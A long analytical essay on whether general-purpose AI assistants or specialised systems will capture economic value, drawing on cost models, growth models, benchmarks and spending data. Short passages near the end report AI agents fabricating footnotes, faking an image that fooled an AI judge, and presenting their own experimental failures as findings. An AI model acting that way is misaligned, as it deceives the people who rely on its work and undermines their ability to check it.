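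So the size of the market that only general assistants can serve depends on how much tasks differ between firms. Ingredient checks are probably similar in most bakeries, but nobody will sell a product that reconciles one bakery's handwritten delivery notes with its own odd spreadsheet. Office work seems to me to include a lot of such firm-specific tasks, but we can't estimate their share from the vision studies, and Svanberg and colleagues left open how many language tasks a model could do without further training.

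### Transfer between tasks

In the cost model, *G* stays fixed however many tasks the general system has to learn. *Generalist AI doesn't scale* disputes this. A model with *N* parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, needs a number of examples proportional to *N*, and each example takes computation proportional to *N*. The total computation for training therefore grows with *N*². Splitting the model into *k* experts, each with *N*/*k* parameters, reduces the total to *N*²/*k*, so training ten experts would take a tenth as much computation as training one generalist.

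That calculation assumes that the experts have nothing in common to learn. Suppose the generalist has to learn 100 units of material, which takes 100², or 10,000, units of effort. Ten experts with 10 units of material each need only 1,000 in total. But if every expert needs the same 30 units, such as grammar and arithmetic, each has to learn those plus 7 of its own, and the ten together need 10 × 37², or 13,690. The experts lose their advantage once the shared material passes about 24 units.

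This effect, where learning one task makes another easier, is called transfer. It spreads the cost of common skills across many tasks and lowers *a*, because a model that already reads contracts and follows instructions needs little extra training to read leases. Transfer appears to be stronger in language than in vision. Svanberg and colleagues suggest this could be because developers have more text than images to train on, or because language models learn more from unlabelled data.

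*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, an essay on LessWrong, makes an extreme version of this argument. Seb Krier had written that most of AI's value would come from "products, not models", because products adapt a model to what particular users need. The essay replies that adapting a model is a skill, which a sufficiently general AI can learn. It adds that the leading general-purpose models are the best at nearly every task AI does well, with minor exceptions such as Go, and concludes that it makes little sense to train many different AIs. This fairly describes work with text, but it overlooks a lot of valuable work done by systems that aren't frontier language models, such as robotaxis and most trading algorithms.

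### The bitter lesson

The essay appeals to the "bitter lesson", an idea from a 2019 article by the AI researcher Richard Sutton. As Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* recounts, Sutton argued that researchers repeatedly try to build human expertise into their systems and lose to methods that make better use of more computation. In chess, brute-force search on special hardware beat programs that encoded expert knowledge.

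Lukas Petersson applied the lesson to companies in *AI founders will learn the bitter lesson* (2025). Many start-ups surround a model with software that compensates for its weaknesses, for instance by breaking a job into fixed steps. Petersson expects this software to lose its value as models improve and general-purpose applications become reliable enough to do the same job without it.

In the cost model, this shortens the time a specialist has to recover *F*. A system that costs $1.765 million up front and stays ahead for five years has to earn $353,000 a year above its running costs to break even. If a new general-purpose model overtakes it after one year, it has to earn the full $1.765 million in that year. Some products would still earn that much, so specialising can be rational even with a short lead, but long, expensive projects become hard to justify.

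But Sutton's lesson is about how to build a system, not how many tasks it should do. The chess machines that proved him right could only play chess. A company can follow the lesson and stay specialised, as Raykar (2025) shows by distinguishing two kinds of engineering. The first is writing long instructions and fixed workflows that tell a model how to think, which can hold back a stronger model. The second is building an environment that gives the model feedback on its work. For example, a tax-software firm that forces every return through twelve set steps would have to rewrite its product for each new model. If the firm instead built a checker that catches wrong returns, a better model would make the checker more useful.

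The lesson also doesn't clearly favor today's general-purpose models. Peike Li quotes Sutton as saying in September 2025 that large language models learn from training data, not from experience. Much of that data is text that people wrote, which is a kind of human expertise. But developers now also train models by trial and error on tasks such as coding, so the objection is weaker than it would have been a few years earlier.

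### What can protect a specialist

A specialist can keep its customers without a better model if it has something that a general assistant lacks. The advantage people usually suggest is private data. Svanberg and colleagues describe a maker of industrial parts that wanted to identify its own products from customers' photographs of broken ones. Developers of general-purpose models are unlikely to have enough pictures of those parts. In an online discussion of *AI founders will learn the bitter lesson*, one commenter gave the example of a drug company whose knowledge of a new compound sits in several internal systems. The commenter added that connecting those systems is usually more a problem of people than of technology.

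In both examples, though, the data belongs to the customer. The parts maker could give its photographs to a specialist vendor or to a general assistant. Private data protects a vendor only when the vendor holds it, for example because it has collected records from hundreds of clients. But clients may refuse to let a vendor pool their records with those of competitors.

Commenters on the LessWrong essay raised the related objection that any AI needs the context of a particular job, and that giving it that context amounts to specialising it. Its author replied that the context is small, since people become competent in most jobs within six months to three years. Both can be right, but which kind of product captures the value depends on who supplies the context. The value comes through a general assistant if the bakery's owner explains the job to it, and through a specialised product if a vendor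 sells the same model with the trade's rules already loaded. Better models should need a shorter explanation, which favours the assistant, but many owners will pay to avoid explaining anything.

Liability can work in a specialist's favour too. Suppose one reviewed contract in a thousand contains a missed clause that costs the client $50,000, an expected loss of $50 per contract. A vendor that accepts this liability can charge about $50 more per contract than an equally accurate assistant whose terms leave the risk with the user. On average, the vendor will pay that $50 back out in claims, so it gains only if clients dislike the risk enough to pay more than $50, or if it understands its own error rate better than an insurer would.

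Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents. Whether regulation favours specialised systems depends on how approval works. If a regulator requires approval for each use, at a cost of *R*, both *F* and *a* rise by *R*, so the difference between them stays the same, as does the number of tasks at which the general system becomes cheaper. But tasks in the tail worth less than *a + R* now stay with people. A specialist gains an advantage if it already has approval, or if the general developer has to seek approval again whenever it changes its model. A specialist can keep an approved version unchanged for years, even one that runs on a general-purpose model.

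Access to customers' systems may be the most effective protection, but whoever controls a system decides who gets it. A supplier of hospital record systems could let its own agent write to patients' files and refuse everyone else's. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) gives examples from phones. It attributes the defeat of Pebble, an early smartwatch maker, to structural barriers rather than worse features. Apple also rejected the iPhone version of f.lux, which reduces blue light from screens, for using non-public parts of Apple's software, and later built a similar feature into the phone. Developers of general-purpose models could similarly restrict access for specialised products that depend on their models, or copy those products. A specialist that can switch to another developer's model, or run an open-weight one, is much harder to push out.

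## What do growth models say about general, autonomous AI?

Economists use growth models to relate an economy's output to its workers, equipment and ideas, and to estimate how much output would rise if AI added to any of the three. Two such analyses predict very large gains from AI that does people's work by itself, and both seem at first to favour general assistants over narrow systems.

### Ordinary work or research

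The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all singled out science as a main source of AI's benefits. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, argued against this in the group's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They expect most of the value to come from AI that does ordinary jobs across the economy.

Labour productivity in the US grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 percentage points of that to research and development (R&D) by private firms. Erdil and Barnett add another 0.2 points for public research, which is smaller in scale but has larger side benefits, bringing the total to 0.4 points, or about 20% of the growth. Roughly half of the growth came from giving each worker more equipment, and much of the rest came from better management,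 learning on the job and the spread of know-how.

Erdil and Barnett then compare the elasticities of output for labour and R&D. The labour elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when labour rises by 1%, and in the US it is around 0.6. Doubling labour and changing nothing else would therefore multiply output by 2^0.6, a gain of about 52%. They think the R&D elasticity is probably a fifth as large, in which case doubling R&D would raise output by about 9%. Even if R&D drove all of the growth that extra labour and equipment can't explain, its elasticity would be about 0.3, and doubling it would raise output by 23%.

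By their figures, labour in general costs about 20 times as much as research labour, so an AI that did 5% of all paid work would replace as much spending as one that did all of the research. This gives companies a strong reason to sell AI for ordinary work.

It is a weaker guide to where AI would do the most good. By Erdil and Barnett's figures, 1% more labour adds five times as much output as 1% more research but costs 20 times as much. A dollar of extra research would therefore add about four times as much output as a dollar of ordinary labour. The true ratio is probably lower, since research also needs laboratories and equipment. Still, if AI workers are scarce at first, society might gain most by putting them into research. Companies may not do so, because most of the benefit of research goes to people other than the firm that pays for it, as Epoch AI points out.

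Erdil and Barnett also expect research jobs to be among the harder ones to automate. They went through 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that AI could do only six of them by abstract reasoning alone, including one of the five most important. The others involve work such as preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They argue that an AI that could do all of that could already do most ordinary jobs.

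AI research may be an exception. It involves little physical work and little regulation, and its researchers earn so much that replacing them would save money even if AI workers were expensive to run. Mistakes also do less harm than in a job like surgery, because a team can try many ideas and keep the best one. AI companies know this work well and have years of internal records to train on. If they automated it early, better AI could speed up the automation of everything else.

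Erdil and Barnett reply that AI research needs computing power for experiments, not just ideas, so faster researchers would soon be waiting for chips. They admit that nobody has a good estimate of how tight this limit is, and AI that improved chip design could loosen it. They also point out that earlier automation of programming didn't lead to a scientific boom. That was reasonable evidence about early coding tools, but coding agents have improved a great deal since.

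Another objection is that GDP is an incomplete measure of value. A cure for cancer would be worth far more to patients than its sales revenue, and GDP would miss most of the difference. Governments may also care more about research into chips, weapons and cyber defence than about whatever adds most to output. For either reason, Erdil and Barnett could be right about GDP and still underrate research.

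### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two imagined futures. In Tool World, AI only helps people do their work. In Agent World, AI agents can replace any worker and can multiply. Output in both depends on the same equation:

**output = capital^0.35 × (technology × labour)^0.65**

Labour in Tool World consists only of human workers, while in Agent World it also includes AI agents, each of which does the work of one to ten people. If there were as many agents as human workers and each did one person's work, labour would double and output would rise by 57% before anyone invested in more equipment. If each agent did the work of ten people, output would be almost five times as large as without them.

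The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy buys and how many agents each unit of hardware can run. Hardware gets 15% cheaper every year. Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, falling prices also increase the number of agents each unit can run, which represents agents helping to create more agents.

A second equation describes technology, which advances in proportion to research effort but gets harder to improve as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, AI tools make each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive, so 100 researchers could do the work of at most 190 without tools. In Agent World, AI agents also work as researchers, each doing the work of one to 20 people. If 1,000 agents each did the work of two people, they and the 100 humans would together do the work of 2,100 researchers.

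Many of these values are guesses, so Sytsma ran a Monte Carlo simulation, running the model 1,000 times with different inputs for the years 2025 to 2045. His sampling method spread the values evenly across each input's range. Both worlds began every run with the same GDP, population, equipment and technology.

| Annual GDP growth, 2025–2045 | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mean of all runs** | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
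| **Median run** | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |

Agent World's economy grows faster than Tool World's, by 3.8 percentage points a year on average and 2.6 points at the median. By 2045 its GDP is on average about 3.6 times as large. A minority of runs with explosive growth account for much of that gap. At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy would end up only about 1.65 times as large.

Tool World grows slightly faster in roughly 2% of runs. Going by the equations, this seems possible because human researchers in Agent World get no boost from AI tools. If tools would make 100 researchers as productive as 150, then replacing those tools with 20 agents, each as productive as one unaided researcher, cuts the research effort to the equivalent of 120 researchers.

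The gap depends most on the number of agents that a unit of computing can run and the share of GDP that goes into AI computing, followed by the research productivity of each agent. But an input's influence depends partly on the range that the modeller allows it. The number of agents per unit varies by a factor of 1,000, and Sytsma classes it as highly speculative, with no direct evidence. The largest gains come late and only in some runs. Where agents make up at least 90% of researchers, Agent World is growing more than 15 percentage points faster by 2045, while a share below 25% makes little difference.

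Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe and that the transition costs nothing, so his figures are closer to an upper bound than a forecast. He also calculates that Tool World would need other benefits, such as greater safety, to cancel Agent World's advantage through 2045. Those benefits would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the GDP of 2025, depending on how much society dislikes risk. He considers that a fairly low bar if Agent World carries a risk of catastrophe.

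### Broad automation without general systems

In Erdil and Barnett's argument, "broad" describes the range of work that AI takes over, and many narrow systems could cover that range. If 1,000 narrow systems each automated a different thousandth of American labour, the elasticity of 0.6 and the estimate of past research's contribution would apply just as they would if one general assistant had automated it all. Erdil and Barnett's figures compare ordinary work with research and have no bearing on which form of AI does either.

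Sytsma's model has a similar gap. He describes Tool World as a future of narrow systems that assist people and Agent World as one of general systems that act alone. The two worlds differ in both generality and autonomy, so his 3.8 points measure the combined effect. A robotaxi fits neither world, because it is too narrow for Agent World and too autonomous for Tool World. A general assistant that needs approval for every action also fits neither world.

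To isolate the effect of generality, we would have to compare general agents with a collection of narrow agents that also work autonomously. The equations would give the same result for both, provided the narrow agents could together fill every job and cost the same to run. The gap arises because AI labour can grow without more people, whereas the human population limits Tool World by definition, as Sytsma acknowledges. The model is therefore a case for autonomy, provided AI can do all of the work.

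Erdil and Barnett come closer to arguing for general systems when they discuss which abilities AI lacks. In a recorded conversation about their forecasts, they say that AI's main value will come from very ordinary work. Erdil argues that most jobs depend on the same everyday skills, such as carrying out a simple plan and changing it when circumstances change. If so, a system that acquired those skills for one job would have much of what it needs for the next. Erdil doubted that AI would acquire them soon, partly because Anthropic's Claude had needed about 72 hours to get through one cave in a Pokémon game. Agents have become far more capable since then, which weakens his case for a long wait but not his claim that most jobs share these skills.

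### Weak links

Narrow systems will probably do some tasks well and leave the rest to people, so their value depends heavily on how much the economy gains when only some tasks are automated. In Sytsma's model, agents are perfect substitutes for human workers, and no task requires a person. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, instead treat tasks as "weak links", meaning that every task is essential and plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another.

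They illustrate this with an extreme case. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP, while everything else stays the same. Output then rises by a factor of

**(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))**

Here *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti mostly set it to 0.3. At 0.5, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law with an infinitely fast machine.

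| Tasks with infinite productivity | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of GDP (roughly the software industry) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times |
| One third of GDP (roughly all cognitive work) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| Two thirds of GDP | 1.6 times | 3 times |
| 95% of GDP | 3.6 times | 20 times |

Unlimited free software would raise GDP by only 1% or 2%, because the economy would still need people to build houses and look after patients. Automating each additional share of GDP adds more to output than automating the last. If *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.3, automating the first third of GDP raises output by about 20%, and automating the second third adds about twice as much. These results are very sensitive to *σ*, though. At 0.75, automating the first third alone would more than triple output.

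Weak links also affect who gets paid. Suppose *σ* is 0.5 and machines become ten times as productive at tasks that make up a third of GDP. Output rises by 43%, but in a competitive market the price of those tasks falls so far that they shrink from 33% of GDP to about 5%. The gains go to whoever supplies the tasks that are still scarce, and at first that will mostly be people. A company that perfects one narrow task, or a general assistant that many rivals can match, could therefore keep very little of the substantial value it creates.

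Past automation suggests that coverage matters. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but had kept improving the machines they already used, 87% of later growth in total factor productivity would not have happened. (Total factor productivity is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital.) The figure depends on ChatGPT's estimates of when firms automated each task, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". It also falls to 57% if tasks are even harder to substitute for one another. On either estimate, most of the growth came from using machines for more tasks. But combine harvesters, welding robots and other narrow machines did much of that work, so wide coverage doesn't necessarily require general systems.

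Jones and Tonetti simulate two extreme futures. If AI continues the historical pattern of private business, average income in 2060 will be only 13% above its existing trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, annual growth approaches 10% by 2040 and then explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement over AI and growth to the weight economists give such bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to come sooner than Jones assumes and, largely for that reason, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040.

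Other economists have produced much lower estimates for the near term. Jones and Tonetti report that Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of the choices behind that estimate and arrived at 0.7 points. Over ten years, those rates would raise productivity by about 1% and about 7%, respectively. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones as calling AI "likely" the most transformative technology of the modern era, even though he expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term.

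Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, because breaking one link can stop a whole chain. This makes GDP a doubtful guide to danger. For example, an AI that excelled at software engineering might add little to output by itself, yet someone could use it to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

### Bundles, chains and shared data

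One badly done step can ruin a whole job. Economists call this O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a contract review has five steps, each done well 90% of the time, and the review is useful only if all five go well. That happens 0.9^5, or 59%, of the time. Perfecting one step raises the rate to 66%, and perfecting four raises it to only 90%, because the fifth still fails 10% of the time.

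Each improvement in this example adds more than the last, from 7 percentage points for the first to 9 for the fourth. Firms may therefore prefer to automate several tasks together, as *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) finds in its model. The paper also finds that automation can raise the pay of the people who remain. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review documents and can take more care over strategy. If that care raised the lawyer's success rate on the fifth step from 90% to 97%, the whole review would succeed 97% of the time.

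*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) shows that the order of tasks matters too. Suppose AI does the first and third steps of a job, and a person spends four minutes checking each result. The person does the second step by hand in three minutes, which is quicker than having AI do it and checking the result for four. The job then takes 11 minutes of the person's time. But if AI did all three steps in a row, a single six-minute check might be enough. In that case, AI should do the second step even though the person is better at it. The paper also finds that, in practice, AI is more likely to do a step when it already does the neighbouring ones.

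When tasks come in bundles or chains, a system that can do adjacent tasks has an advantage, which favours a general assistant over a set of unconnected narrow tools. But a specialised product that covers one whole workflow has the same advantage, and so do narrow systems that can pass work to each other without a person in between. A firm needs a system broad enough to finish the job, and that system can be far narrower than a general assistant.

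In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) present a growth model that includes transfer between tasks, the main advantage of a general system. In their model, data improves AI at the tasks it already does and extends it to new ones, and how fast automation proceeds in the short run depends on how much data from one task helps with others. They find that even where AI eventually takes over all tasks, the final phase of automation is always slow, so people would keep doing some work for a long time whether general or narrow AI did the rest.

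## How do general and specialised systems compare on the same work?

In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained a language model for finance, called BloombergGPT. It had 50 billion parameters, and about half of its training text came from financial documents that the company had collected over decades. Later that year, researchers at Queen's University and J.P. Morgan found that OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4 did better than BloombergGPT at judging the mood of financial news and at answering numerical questions about company reports. However, models trained only to pick out the names of companies and people still did better than GPT-4 at that task.

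GPT-4 was probably also much larger than BloombergGPT, so the result may reflect OpenAI's budget more than the effect of specialisation. A cleaner test is to compare a general-purpose model with a version of it trained further on one field. Jeong and colleagues did this for medicine in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), using medical models published by other groups. On medical questions, the medical versions beat the originals in only 12% of comparisons, tied in about half and did worse in 38%. The originals had probably already been trained on a lot of medical text. Training on a hospital's private records might have added more, but the medical versions were not trained on such records.

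### A market of specialised agents

Developers can also specialise a model without training it, by giving it narrower instructions and fewer tools. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a group of agents specialised in this way could beat a single agent with all the instructions and tools.

The agents compete in an artificial market. Each has a written condition for when to act, instructions for what to do, a fixed bid and a balance of play money. At each step, the agents whose conditions are met enter an auction, and the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward from the task. Suppose a search agent bids 2 and finds the right company filing. A reading agent then bids 3, answers the question and earns 10. The reading agent gains 7. The search agent gains 1 without answering the question, because it paid 2 for its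 turn and received 3 from the reading agent. Agents also pay rent between tasks. The system deletes agents that run out of money, rewrites the prompts of rich agents to make new variants, and adds corrected versions of the failed agents.

One test used questions about company filings to compare a market of specialist agents, each with one of four tools, with a single agent that had all four. The market averaged 52.5% and the single agent 45.0%. The market's advantage in mathematics is less certain. For one model, the headline comparison is 57.0% for the market against 51.9% for a single agent, but 57.0% was the market's best run. Its average was 43.9%, below the single agent's score.

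Qi and colleagues also added an agent with all four tools to the finance market to see whether it would take over. It multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then shrank back to one copy, while agents that could only search company filings or only search the web grew to between five and eight copies. The researchers say this happened because the generalist's prompt filled up with broad advice about many jobs, while each specialist's prompt became more precise about one.

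All of these agents ran on the same unchanged model, so the experiment compares prompts. It is decent evidence that short instructions about one job can work better than long instructions about several, at least with the models tested. That advantage could shrink as models get better at following long instructions. The experiment doesn't test whether a model built for finance would beat a general-purpose one.

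The result carries over to real markets even less well. The system sets each new agent's bid just above the highest competing bid, which guarantees it one trial, and then never changes the bid, so no agent can win business by cutting its price. Handing work from one agent to the next is also free, whereas a firm that buys four specialised products has to negotiate four contracts and make the products work together. A vendor could spare its customers that work by selling the whole market of agents as one product. Customers would type in a question and get an answer, with no reason to care that several specialists had produced it.

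### General agents against purpose-built methods

In chip design, Qi and colleagues compared language agents with a true narrow system, DOSA, a search method built in 2023 to decide how a chip should carry out a neural network's calculations. They tested both on 24 calculations from an image-recognition network. The score was energy use multiplied by running time, so lower is better. DOSA averaged 80.2. A single agent running Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small general-purpose model from Google, averaged 43.1, and a market of agents running the same model averaged 39.3.

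The general-purpose model beat the purpose-built method by 46%, and dividing the work among specialised agents improved the score by only another 9%. This is surprising because narrow systems should be strongest on tasks with a precise numerical score, though a score also helps a general agent, which can try an arrangement, check the result and try again. On the hardest calculations, the market repeatedly found an arrangement, missed by DOSA, that keeps partial results in the chip's fast memory. Engineers already knew this pattern, so it may well have been in the model's training data.

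This comparison covers only one specialised method, which is three years old, and a newer one might do better. A fair comparison would also count the cost of each search, since a language model is an expensive way to propose settings. A chip designer could also use both systems, by having an agent run DOSA and then try to improve on its answer.

General-purpose models have recently entered robotics. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its new models made substantial progress on robotics tests. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) says Anthropic reported scores of 64.9% for Fable 5.2 and 29.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at controlling a simulated two-armed robot. Anthropic ran the test itself, and both models are general-purpose. A factory owner would also need to know how Fable 5.2 compares with a model trained only to control that robot, and whether it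 can react fast enough on a real production line. Until someone tests that, the score shows that a general model can do some of a narrow system's work, but not that it should replace one.

### Value per unit of energy

Buyers also care about cost, and a weaker model can be worth choosing if it uses far fewer resources. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, measured this for five open-weight models on 220 tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic assignments from 44 occupations. An AI judge compared each output with a human expert's. If the output was at least as good, the researchers valued it at the expert's hours multiplied by the median wage for the occupation. If it was worse, they valued it at zero. They then calculated:

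**net value per joule = (value of successful outputs − cost of running the model) / energy used**

GLM 5.2, the most capable of the five, produced the most value per task. Gemma 4 31B produced 56% as much net value with 23% of the energy. Working from those percentages gives the following approximate figures:

| | GLM 5.2 | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| **Net value per task** | $72 | $40 |
| **Energy per task** | 0.43 megajoules | 0.10 megajoules |
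| **Net value per megajoule** | $170 | $410 |

The better choice depends on whether tasks or power are scarce. Gemma, the smaller model, uses about a tenth of a kilowatt-hour less per task, which saves a cent or two of electricity, but it produces $32 less work. An office with 100 tasks to finish should therefore use GLM 5.2, which would earn it about $7,200 instead of $4,000. Gemma is the better choice for a data centre that has more tasks than it can power, because it produces more than twice as much value per megajoule.

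The calculation subtracts the cost of running the model but not the cost of checking its work. A checking cost hurts the smaller model more, because that model produces less value per task. By the figures above, Gemma's advantage per megajoule disappears if checking costs about $31 a task, or roughly 45 minutes of someone's time at $40 an hour. That is a realistic amount of time to spend checking a spreadsheet or legal memo that took an expert hours to make.

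Zeinali and colleagues also compared GLM 5.2 with experts who used AI. Those experts worked faster, and GLM 5.2 matched their output only about half as often as it did that of experts working alone. Its net value per joule fell by 70%. This comparison is more relevant for a firm whose staff already use a chatbot, and it suggests that much of the value people credit to autonomous AI is available from AI that only assists.

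All five models are general-purpose, so the study compares large models with small ones, not general systems with specialised ones. Its results are still relevant to specialised products, which often run on small models. Fine-tuning Gemma for one of the 44 occupations could plausibly close part of the $32 gap without using more energy, but the study didn't test this.

### What general assistants still fail to do

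By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched human experts on GDPval, although Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) described AI's economic effects as still muted. The same model passed only 2.5% of projects on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. A project passes if human judges decide that the AI's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered.

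Within a year, general assistants have gone from completing almost none of these projects to completing two in five. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5 less than a year after the benchmark's release. By November, Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, about twice the score of Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic results that Hinchcliffe relays.

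The projects don't represent all work. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that tasks in both collections are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could take over a profession. The results also depend on the judge. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that agreed with people about older models but passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed only 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom. The picture didn't resemble its 3D model, but only someone who opened the 3D model would notice. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, which is a reason to trust the rankings in *Joules-to-GDP*, which also relied on an AI judge, more than its dollar values.

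Epoch AI has been testing models on its own staff's work. In February, agents failed all three tasks that one of its researchers set. For one task, ChatGPT's agent had to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, and it made up the footnotes. In October, the group gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65% of the requirements a human employee would have to meet.

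Despite the score of 65%, Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. The errors could also be hard to spot. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six newer models. None met the employee standard on any task, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research they tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

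This is one research group grading a handful of its own tasks, but the failures are informative. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needs judgement. By October, Fable 5.1 was so reliable at making basic charts that Epoch dropped that task from the test and partly automated it. A company could also build a specialised product to make basic charts, but it would struggle to build one that decides which finding matters, because nobody can write down in advance what a good answer looks like. When general assistants fail at this kind of work, people keep doing it, so the work doesn't go to narrow systems.

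### When the specialist wins

Specialised systems have their most reliable advantage when the volume of work is high. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $26.54 per task on a leading set of benchmarks. At that price, a company with a million such tasks a year would pay $26.5 million, enough for nine of the vision systems that Svanberg and colleagues costed at $2.9 million each, including five years of operation. Few firms have a million tasks as hard as those in a benchmark, and they can use a cheaper general-purpose model for easier ones. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks.

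A large model can be too slow for some work, however good its answers are. In the tests O'Shei describes, Fable 5.2 took more than four minutes to begin its answer and 45 minutes to finish an average task. Anthropic sells a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price, but even at that speed the answer would take more than a minute and a half to begin. A lawyer can wait that long for a contract review, but the delay would be too long for algorithmic trading or braking a car.

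The chip-design result shows that a numerical objective is a weaker predictor of a narrow system's advantage than it first appears. Such an objective favours a narrow system when the best approach is to test millions of options, using little time and computing power on each, as a chess engine or a route optimiser does. When each test is slow or expensive, choosing which options to test matters more, and a general-purpose model's broad knowledge can help more than a specialist's efficient search.

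Private data gives a specialised model even less protection from competition. Bloomberg's archive didn't keep BloombergGPT ahead of general-purpose models, partly because users can give those models the relevant report along with the question. Private data should matter more when the useful pattern is spread across millions of records, as in fraud detection, because those records won't fit in a prompt.

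In many of these tests, the best system was a general-purpose model using narrower tools. The strongest agents in the finance test searched company filings, and those in the chip-design test used a program that scored each arrangement. On the Remote Labor Index, agents had access to more than 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D modelling and FreeCAD for engineering drawings. There is too little evidence to estimate how often this combination wins, because few of the experiments also tested the same model without its tools or let it call the specialised system it was compared with.

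Biologists seem to have settled on a similar division of labour. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, found that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold. They use the language models for work that AlphaFold can't do, such as reviewing literature and writing code.

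## Where does the money spent on generative AI go, and who keeps it?

What businesses spend on AI reflects its price, its speed and the trouble of checking its work, as well as the capabilities that benchmarks measure. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), the venture capital firm's annual report on generative AI, which produces text, code or images, gives a detailed estimate of what businesses buy. Menlo estimates that businesses were spending $177 billion a year on deploying generative AI by September 2026, up from $33 billion in 2025.

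Menlo has a financial interest in these numbers. It invests in Anthropic, which leads its ranking of model sellers. It also invests in OpenRouter, which provides access to many companies' models and supplied Menlo's data on agents.

The $177 billion is also a run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) treats it as the total for 2026, but THE Journal's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth, Report Finds* (2026) notes that businesses had not spent that much by September. The year's total will probably be lower because spending began the year at a much lower rate.

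Menlo combined a survey with its own model of the market. The survey covered nearly 400 American decision-makers in September, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！* (岳, 2026), an article in a Chinese business newspaper. Average spending was 4.7 times the previous year's level, but the median was only 2.2 times, so a few heavy spenders account for much of the growth.

### Is a coding agent a general assistant?

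Applications, the finished products that people use, account for $77.3 billion of the $177 billion. Businesses spend $34.0 billion of that on coding tools and $25.0 billion on chatbots. General assistants make up about 32% of application spending if only the chatbots count, and about 76% if the coding tools do too.

The choice even reverses the trend. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025*, Menlo's previous report, divided applications into "horizontal" products for any kind of work ($8.4 billion), "departmental" products for one job role ($7.3 billion) and "vertical" products for one industry ($3.5 billion). They put coding under departmental products. Separating it out allows a comparison with 2026:

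| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbots and other horizontal products** | $8.4 billion (44%) | $25.0 billion (32%) |
| **Coding tools** | $4.0 billion (21%) | $34.0 billion (44%) |
| **All other applications** | $6.8 billion (35%) | $18.3 billion (24%) |

General assistants' share fell from 44% to 32% if coding counts as specialised, but rose from 65% to 76% if it counts as general.

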